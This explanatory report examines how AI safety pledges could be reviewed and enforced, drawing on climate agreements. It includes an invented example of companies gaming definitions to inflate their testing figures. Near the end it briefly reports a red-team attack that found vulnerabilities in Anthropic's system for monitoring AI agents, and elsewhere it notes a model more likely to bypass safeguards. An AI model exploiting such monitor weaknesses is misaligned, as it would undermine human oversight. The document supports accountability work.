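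Designers could set the length of the pledge cycle by deciding how much they will let models' task horizons grow before pledges are revised. The cycle can last at most 5.7 months if they want the horizon to no more than triple, or a year if they accept a tenfold rise.

A fixed review date is easy to check and prepare for, but a developer may release a much more capable model the week after a review. The alternative is to hold a review when a model shows a new capability, for example when it doubles the task horizon of the last model reviewed or passes a test for helping to make biological weapons. This ties reviews more closely to risk, but somebody has to decide that the trigger has been reached. A developer that runs its own tests can choose easy ones, postpone them or dispute the result. METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold,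 so such disputes are likely even with a cooperative company.

Using both scheduled and triggered reviews would cover more cases. Developers would renew their pledges every year, and an outside evaluator could call an earlier review when a model reached a trigger, even if the model was used only inside the company. Companies can manage that pace, since Anthropic published five new versions of its safety framework in 2026. The agreement should also state what happens when a party is late with its pledge. One option is to write a default pledge in advance, stricter than most parties would choose, and apply it until the new pledge arrives. This would give late parties a reason to hurry, which no government had in February 2025.

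### AI companies that weakened their promises

Companies have weakened their pledges as well as strengthened them. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that promise in early 2025, citing competition and more complex geopolitics. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, allows that the change may have been justified but sees a wider pattern in which companies make bold ethical commitments while the public is watching, then quietly retreat when their market or strategy changes.

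Promises about dangerous models have followed a similar course. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized four companies, including OpenAI, for retreating from promises to pause.

Wildeford describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They would all be better off if everyone were careful, but any one of them can gain customers and time by cutting corners. OpenAI's provision responds to this problem by protecting the company from being the only one to hold back, much as players without a ratchet can protect themselves by contributing less. It also allows one careless developer to lower the standard for others.

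A complete ban on weakening would stop such retreats, but the ratchet experiments suggest that companies would then write weaker frameworks from the start. A ban would also make mistakes permanent, and safety testing is so new that some current rules will turn out to be useless. A better rule would let companies weaken a promise after, say, 60 days' notice, given with their reasons and an outside evaluator's opinion on how the change affects risk. Companies could still tighten a rule immediately in an emergency, but the notice period would prevent them from loosening one the week before a launch.

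### How far shame can push a government

Melnick and Smith (2025), in *Shaming Paris*, built a model of a government that suffers only embarrassment if it breaks its climate pledge. The government gains something from cutting emissions, but each further unit costs it more:

value of cuts = cuts − ½ × λ × cuts²

Here λ measures how costly cuts are for that government. Left alone, it would cut 1/λ units. If it cuts less than it pledged, other countries shame it, at a cost of σ. When others can measure its cuts exactly, the largest pledge it will keep is:

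1/λ + √(2σ/λ)

A government with λ = 2 and σ = 1 would cut 0.5 units without any pledge and will keep any pledge up to 1.5. If it pledges 1.6, it cuts only 0.5 and accepts the shame, because a near miss is as embarrassing as a complete failure. Overambitious pledges can therefore produce less action than moderate ones.

Stronger shame raises the largest pledge the government will keep, but with diminishing returns. Quadrupling the strength of shame, σ, from 1 to 4 raises that pledge from 1.5 to 2.5, which only doubles the extra effort, from 1 unit to 2.

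Elections complicate this, because the government that makes a pledge is often out of office when it falls due. Suppose a greener party has λ = 1 and wants to cut 1 unit. If it pledges 1 while in power, the less green party will keep that pledge if it wins, since 1 is below its limit of 1.5. The less green party can also use a pledge to win votes. If it pledges 2 units, only the greener party would carry that out, so voters who dislike the cost have a reason to vote against the greener party. A government may therefore make an ambitious pledge that it doesn't intend to keep.

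Melnick and Smith mention Britain, where Boris Johnson's Conservative government pledged in 2020 to cut emissions by 68 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Less than three years later, another Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, delayed the phase-out of new petrol and diesel cars and gas boilers, while the Labour opposition looked more likely to impose the costs. The case resembles the trap in the model but is weak evidence for it, because Johnson may have meant his pledge and other issues dominated the 2024 election.

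The model assumes that other countries will do the shaming. Survey research by Tingley and Tomz, whom Melnick and Smith cite, gives this some support. It found that criticism from other countries raises public support for climate commitments. Shaming also depends on measurement. If outsiders can barely tell whether a party kept its word, trying harder does little to protect that party from criticism. This is a serious problem for AI, where even a careful evaluator may be unable to tell whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

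### Courts, border charges and the cost of leaving

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025 gave climate pledges more legal weight. The court held that governments have limited freedom over what they pledge, since each pledge must go beyond the last and reflect the highest possible ambition. A state that breaches its climate obligations may have to end the breach, and to compensate countries it has harmed if they can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the harm. The court also held that states outside the climate treaties have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, so a government that leaves the Paris Agreement would still have that duty.

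The opinion is not binding, however, and the court can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction. The opinion's main effect will probably be in national courts, where judges can use it to interpret their own country's duties. No treaty gives AI pledges a comparable legal basis.

Border carbon charges put a price on emissions without involving a court. Since January 2026, the European Union has applied one to imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. If making a tonne of steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the producer has already paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home when the EU price is €80, the full charge is 2 × (80 − 10) = €140. The EU is phasing the charge in, so the first bills are much smaller. The charge depends on how the steel was made, not on what the exporting country pledged. A government can't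 lower it by pledging less, but it can by introducing its own carbon price and keeping the revenue.

The second US withdrawal shows how easily a large country can leave the Paris Agreement. The government gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later, and the treaty imposed no penalty. According to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because of higher electricity demand and a rebound in coal power. The US was still a member at the time, so membership did not prevent the increase.

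Other countries did not follow the United States in large numbers. Most submitted their new pledges after it announced its exit, although Bill Hare, head of Climate Analytics, says American diplomats pressed them to pull back. But Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that the UN's estimate of the combined emissions cut by 2035 fell within a year from 10 to 6 percent, partly because of the US exit and partly because actual pledges replaced modelled ones.

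Penalties for missing a pledge have limited force if governments can easily leave the agreement. Suppose keeping a pledge would cost a government $10 billion, missing it would bring a $15 billion penalty, and leaving would cost $5 billion. The government would leave, and raising the penalty to $50 billion wouldn't change that, because leaving would still cost $5 billion. Canada avoided Kyoto's penalty by withdrawing. For a penalty to work, designers first have to make membership valuable or leaving expensive.

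### Laws that turn AI promises into duties

California and the EU have both turned parts of the voluntary AI commitments into legal duties. A company that could abandon a voluntary promise at will would have to stop doing business there to avoid them.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the main duties cover | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, normally those above 10²⁵ operations |
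| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework, as companies promised to do in Seoul, and to follow it. A developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may still weaken the framework, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is small for such large companies, at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue even for the smallest developer covered. The law's future is uncertain because Donald Trump ordered federal lawyers in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

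Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act makes the underlying duties mandatory. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance another way. The Act thus sets minimum requirements that a company can't weaken by rewriting its own framework. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

Voluntary promises can gain legal force even without a new law. Wildeford points out that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, one that skipped the test and caused damage would have more trouble defending itself. Similarly, airlines' voluntary safety practices later became the basis for federal rules, but that took decades. And if liability depends on common practice, companies as a group have a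 reason to keep that practice undemanding.

### Penalties and weaker pledges

A harsh penalty for missing a pledge makes a modest pledge more attractive. Suppose a developer will release ten models next year and knows outsiders will test six, eight or ten of them, with equal probability. The developer gains 1 point of goodwill for every model it pledges to have tested and loses a fixed number of points if fewer are tested.

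| Pledge | No penalty | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 models | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 models | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 models | 10 | 8 | 4 |

With no penalty or a small one, the developer pledges to let outsiders test ten models. With a penalty of 9, it pledges six, which it is certain to achieve. The developer then always keeps its pledge, but outsiders may test no more models than they would with a smaller penalty or none.

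This example leaves out that penalties can also make a party try harder. In Melnick and Smith's model, stronger shame raises the largest pledge a government is willing to keep. Whether a penalty leads to more effort or smaller pledges depends on who chooses the pledge and whether the party can control the result. A party that sets its own pledge and is very unsure of the result will mostly protect itself by promising less. In Harstad's model, stricter terms can also reduce the number of countries willing to join.

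The trade-off is less severe when the penalty doesn't depend on the pledge. The EU's border charge applies to emissions whatever a country has promised, and the AI Act's duties apply even to developers with no framework of their own. An AI agreement could separate penalties from pledges in the same way. National law would set minimum duties for testing, security and incident reports, with fines large enough to matter. Pledges would cover what a party is willing to do beyond that minimum. A party that missed a pledge would have to explain why in public and submit a plan to catch up. Anyone who hid a failure or lied about it would still be fined, since honest parties can avoid those fines however much they pledge.

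## One AI pledge followed through a full cycle

In this invented example, three AI companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, pledge that outsiders will test a certain share of their frontier models before use. The example covers the same year twice, first under strict rules and then under weak ones. The companies behave identically both times.

### The year under strict rules

In January, the companies agree on a common goal that outsiders should test 90 percent of all frontier models. Each company then sets its own pledge, using definitions that nobody may change until the year is over:

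- A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or a smaller one that shows a dangerous capability.
- A model counts from the day staff outside its development team start using it, even if the company never releases it.
- A test gives an outside evaluator at least 20 business days with the model and ends before that day.

The second half of the first definition adapts a proposal from *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026).

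By December, the companies have 20 frontier models between them.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Pledged tests | 8 (80%) | 4 (80%) | 3 (60%) | 15 (75%) |
| Actual tests | 5 (50%) | 3 (60%) | 1 (20%) | 9 (45%) |
| Implementation gap | 30 points | 20 points | 40 points | 30 points |

The stocktake reports that outsiders tested 9 of the group's 20 frontier models, or 45 percent. It also reports that if every company had kept its pledge, the share would have been 75 percent, still short of the group's 90 percent goal. The implementation gap is therefore 30 percentage points, or six models, and the ambition gap is 15 points, or three models. The share tested was also 45 percent the year before, when each company had the same number of models and tests, so the pledges have not yet increased testing.

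The reviewers then ask each company about the missing tests. Alder says its only evaluator can handle five models a year. Birch does not send out models that only its own staff use. Cedar's government asked it not to share unreleased models with a foreign testing institute.

Something like Cedar's problem has really happened. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then reversed that decision. A government request may excuse Cedar, but its four models still count as untested.

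Alder responds by hiring a second evaluator for the coming year. It needs three more tests to keep its old pledge, so any higher pledge would require it to do more than it does now.

### The same year under weak rules

Now suppose each company may choose its own definitions, and the stocktake uses whatever reports arrive on time. Outsiders still test the same nine models.

| Change, added to those above it | Models tested | Models counted | Reported share |
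|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| Alder redefines "frontier model" | 9 | 16 | 56% |
| Birch leaves out internal models | 9 | 14 | 64% |
| Cedar misses the reporting deadline | 8 | 9 | 89% |
| The stocktake averages company percentages | 8 | 9 | 92% |

Alder counts a model as a frontier model only if it is more capable than Alder's previous best. This excludes four cheaper, untested models, so Alder reports testing five of six models, or 83 percent. Birch leaves out two untested models that only its staff use and reports testing three of three. Cedar's report arrives after the stocktake. The average of Alder's 83 percent and Birch's 100 percent is 92 percent, so the announced result is that the group has passed its 90 percent goal and that both companies on record have kept their pledges.

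The weak rules reinforce one another. On their own, the first three changes would raise the reported share by 11, 5 and 8 points. The fourth, averaging without weights, would lower it by 2, because Cedar's poor result would count as much as Alder's. Together, the four changes add 47 points, about twice the sum of their separate effects, because each excluded model makes the remaining ones count for more. Fixing only one of the four rules would still leave the reported share between 68 and 89 percent.

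The next round of pledges also looks good, since Birch can raise its pledge from 80 to 100 percent and Alder from 80 to 83 percent, but neither has to test any more models to do so.

Companies and governments have already used definitions like Alder's. The White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Wang and colleagues note that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report and told TechCrunch that it "is not a frontier model", according to an excerpt on AllSides (2025). CyberScoop reports that the testing firm SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse, so a model that falls short of the frontier can still be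 less safe than the one it replaces.

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that Gemini 3.0 Pro was its last "new" flagship under its safety framework, although the company had since released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outsiders tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a pledge that covered only "new" flagships would not have required that test.

Birch leaves out internal models, which can include some of the riskiest. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often give internal models fewer safeguards and more access, such as permission to change code or start training runs. Laws in California and New York require large developers to review risks before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The timing of tests also matters. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*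 (2025) records that outsiders finished testing an OpenAI model only after the company had deployed it broadly among its staff. That test would count under a pledge to test before release, but not under the strict rules above.

### Can an outsider recompute the result?

Both versions of the year produce pledges, reports and a stocktake, so they look much alike on paper. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) uses the term "symbolic compliance" for reviews and documents that satisfy a regulator without materially changing practice or risk. Four questions can help tell symbolic compliance from a system that works. The first is whether outsiders can check the arithmetic.

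Checking the 92 percent figure would require a list of every model, including internal ones, with each model's version, date of first use, evaluator and test dates. Anyone with that list could replace the figure with 9 out of 20 in a few minutes.

The list would also let readers apply a stricter standard than the companies did. Test lengths vary widely, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen that was made with AI help and only partly checked by hand. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while METR spent three weeks on GPT-5. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If four of the nine tests in the example had been shorter than that, the share meeting that standard would be 25 percent.

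Evaluators' independence also varies. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI reported no financial ties to three of the six evaluators whose independence it described. Google DeepMind said it pays outside testers, but never on condition that they reach a particular conclusion. A reader who wants to count only financially independent tests needs to know who ran each one.

Companies rarely publish this much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that they often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations. It can be unclear which model the evaluators tested, so *Silent Updates* (2026) scores providers on whether their published safety evaluations can be linked to the versions in use. Google DeepMind says it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations and did not mention them in the model's summary document.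 The changes may well have been harmless, but outsiders could not have known to ask about them.

Birch may have good reasons to keep its internal models secret. For research papers, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors show sensitive evidence to a confidential panel. Authors who can't do that could still mention the claim the evidence supports, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe to release. Birch could likewise show its list to a reviewer in private. If Birch refused, the stocktake would mark its result as unconfirmed.

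### Could the report have shown failure?

Under the weak rules, Alder chose its definition after it knew which models outsiders had tested, so in almost any year it could have found a definition that put its score above 80 percent. Under the strict rules, each untested model lowered its score.

Definitions dated before the results, and a written statement of what would count as a miss, help answer this question. So do past reports. If dozens of parties have filed reports for years and none has reported a miss, either the pledges are very easy or the reports can't show a miss.

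In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asks companies how far they have implemented their safety frameworks, which at least lets them report incomplete work. In 2026, Google DeepMind answered "fully implemented", OpenAI answered "in progress", and Z.ai reported having no framework. These answers are self-reported, but reviewers can start with what a company admits it has not finished.

The US government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models failed this test in September 2026. The White House had finalized the framework in August but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers may have followed it, but the public could not know what would count as a violation.

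### Did the pledges go beyond existing plans?

Russia met its Kyoto target without trying, so a kept pledge is weak evidence of effort. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom illustrate this in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). In their example, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district without cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

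Some scholars had found that governments usually comply with treaties even without penalties. They blamed most breaches on vague wording or a lack of capacity and saw little need for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that governments choose which treaties to sign and mostly choose easy ones. They measure a treaty's "depth" by how much it requires a country to change what it would otherwise have done. In their model of a trade deal, the threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Near-perfect compliance without any penalty is therefore a reason to check how much the parties promised.

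The depth of the invented pledges can be estimated from the year before:

depth = tests needed to keep the pledge − tests the year before

| | Strict rules | Weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 − 5 = 3 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Birch | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Cedar | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2, but its report came too late to count |

The weak definitions hide Alder's and Birch's failures. They also turn demanding pledges into promises to carry on as before, even though both companies still pledge 80 percent.

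Last year's figure is only a rough guide to what a company would have done without its pledge, and Downs and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own measure. Alder might have planned to hire a second evaluator long before it made its pledge. Budgets, staffing plans and testing contracts from before the pledge would be better evidence, and a reviewer could read them in confidence. The reports that Wang and colleagues propose would also cover whether a company's commitments changed its actions. A company has a strong incentive to say yes, so its answer needs supporting documents.

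### Did a review change anyone's plans?

Alder hired a second evaluator after reviewers asked about its missing tests. Showing that the review led to the hire would require Alder's testing plan from before the review, the reviewers' finding and the revised plan, all with dates. A later report should confirm that the new evaluator tested models. Under the weak rules, this record would not exist, because no missed pledge would have been recorded for reviewers to ask about.

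*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a procedure that would produce most of this evidence. Evaluators working inside a company would report publicly at least every three months and list the recommendations that the company had not yet addressed. The company would publish which of these it intended to adopt and how, and report its progress. An evaluator's findings alone don't pass this test. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The review was clearly more than a formality, but whether it made the system safer depends on what Anthropic then repaired.

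Release dates can also help show whether reviews affect companies' decisions. Twelve days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Apollo Research received a first version. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time, according to miclchen's list. Anthropic launched the model without one. This single case proves little, since other evaluators had also tested the model. But if no review at any company ever delays a launch, restricts a model or leads to a new safeguard, the reviews probably come too late or have too little influence to matter.

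Counting changes can also mislead. A company could hold back an easy improvement until reviewers recommend it, and a careful company may have nothing important to fix. The most informative cases are those where a reviewer found a serious problem and fixing it would take the company time or money.
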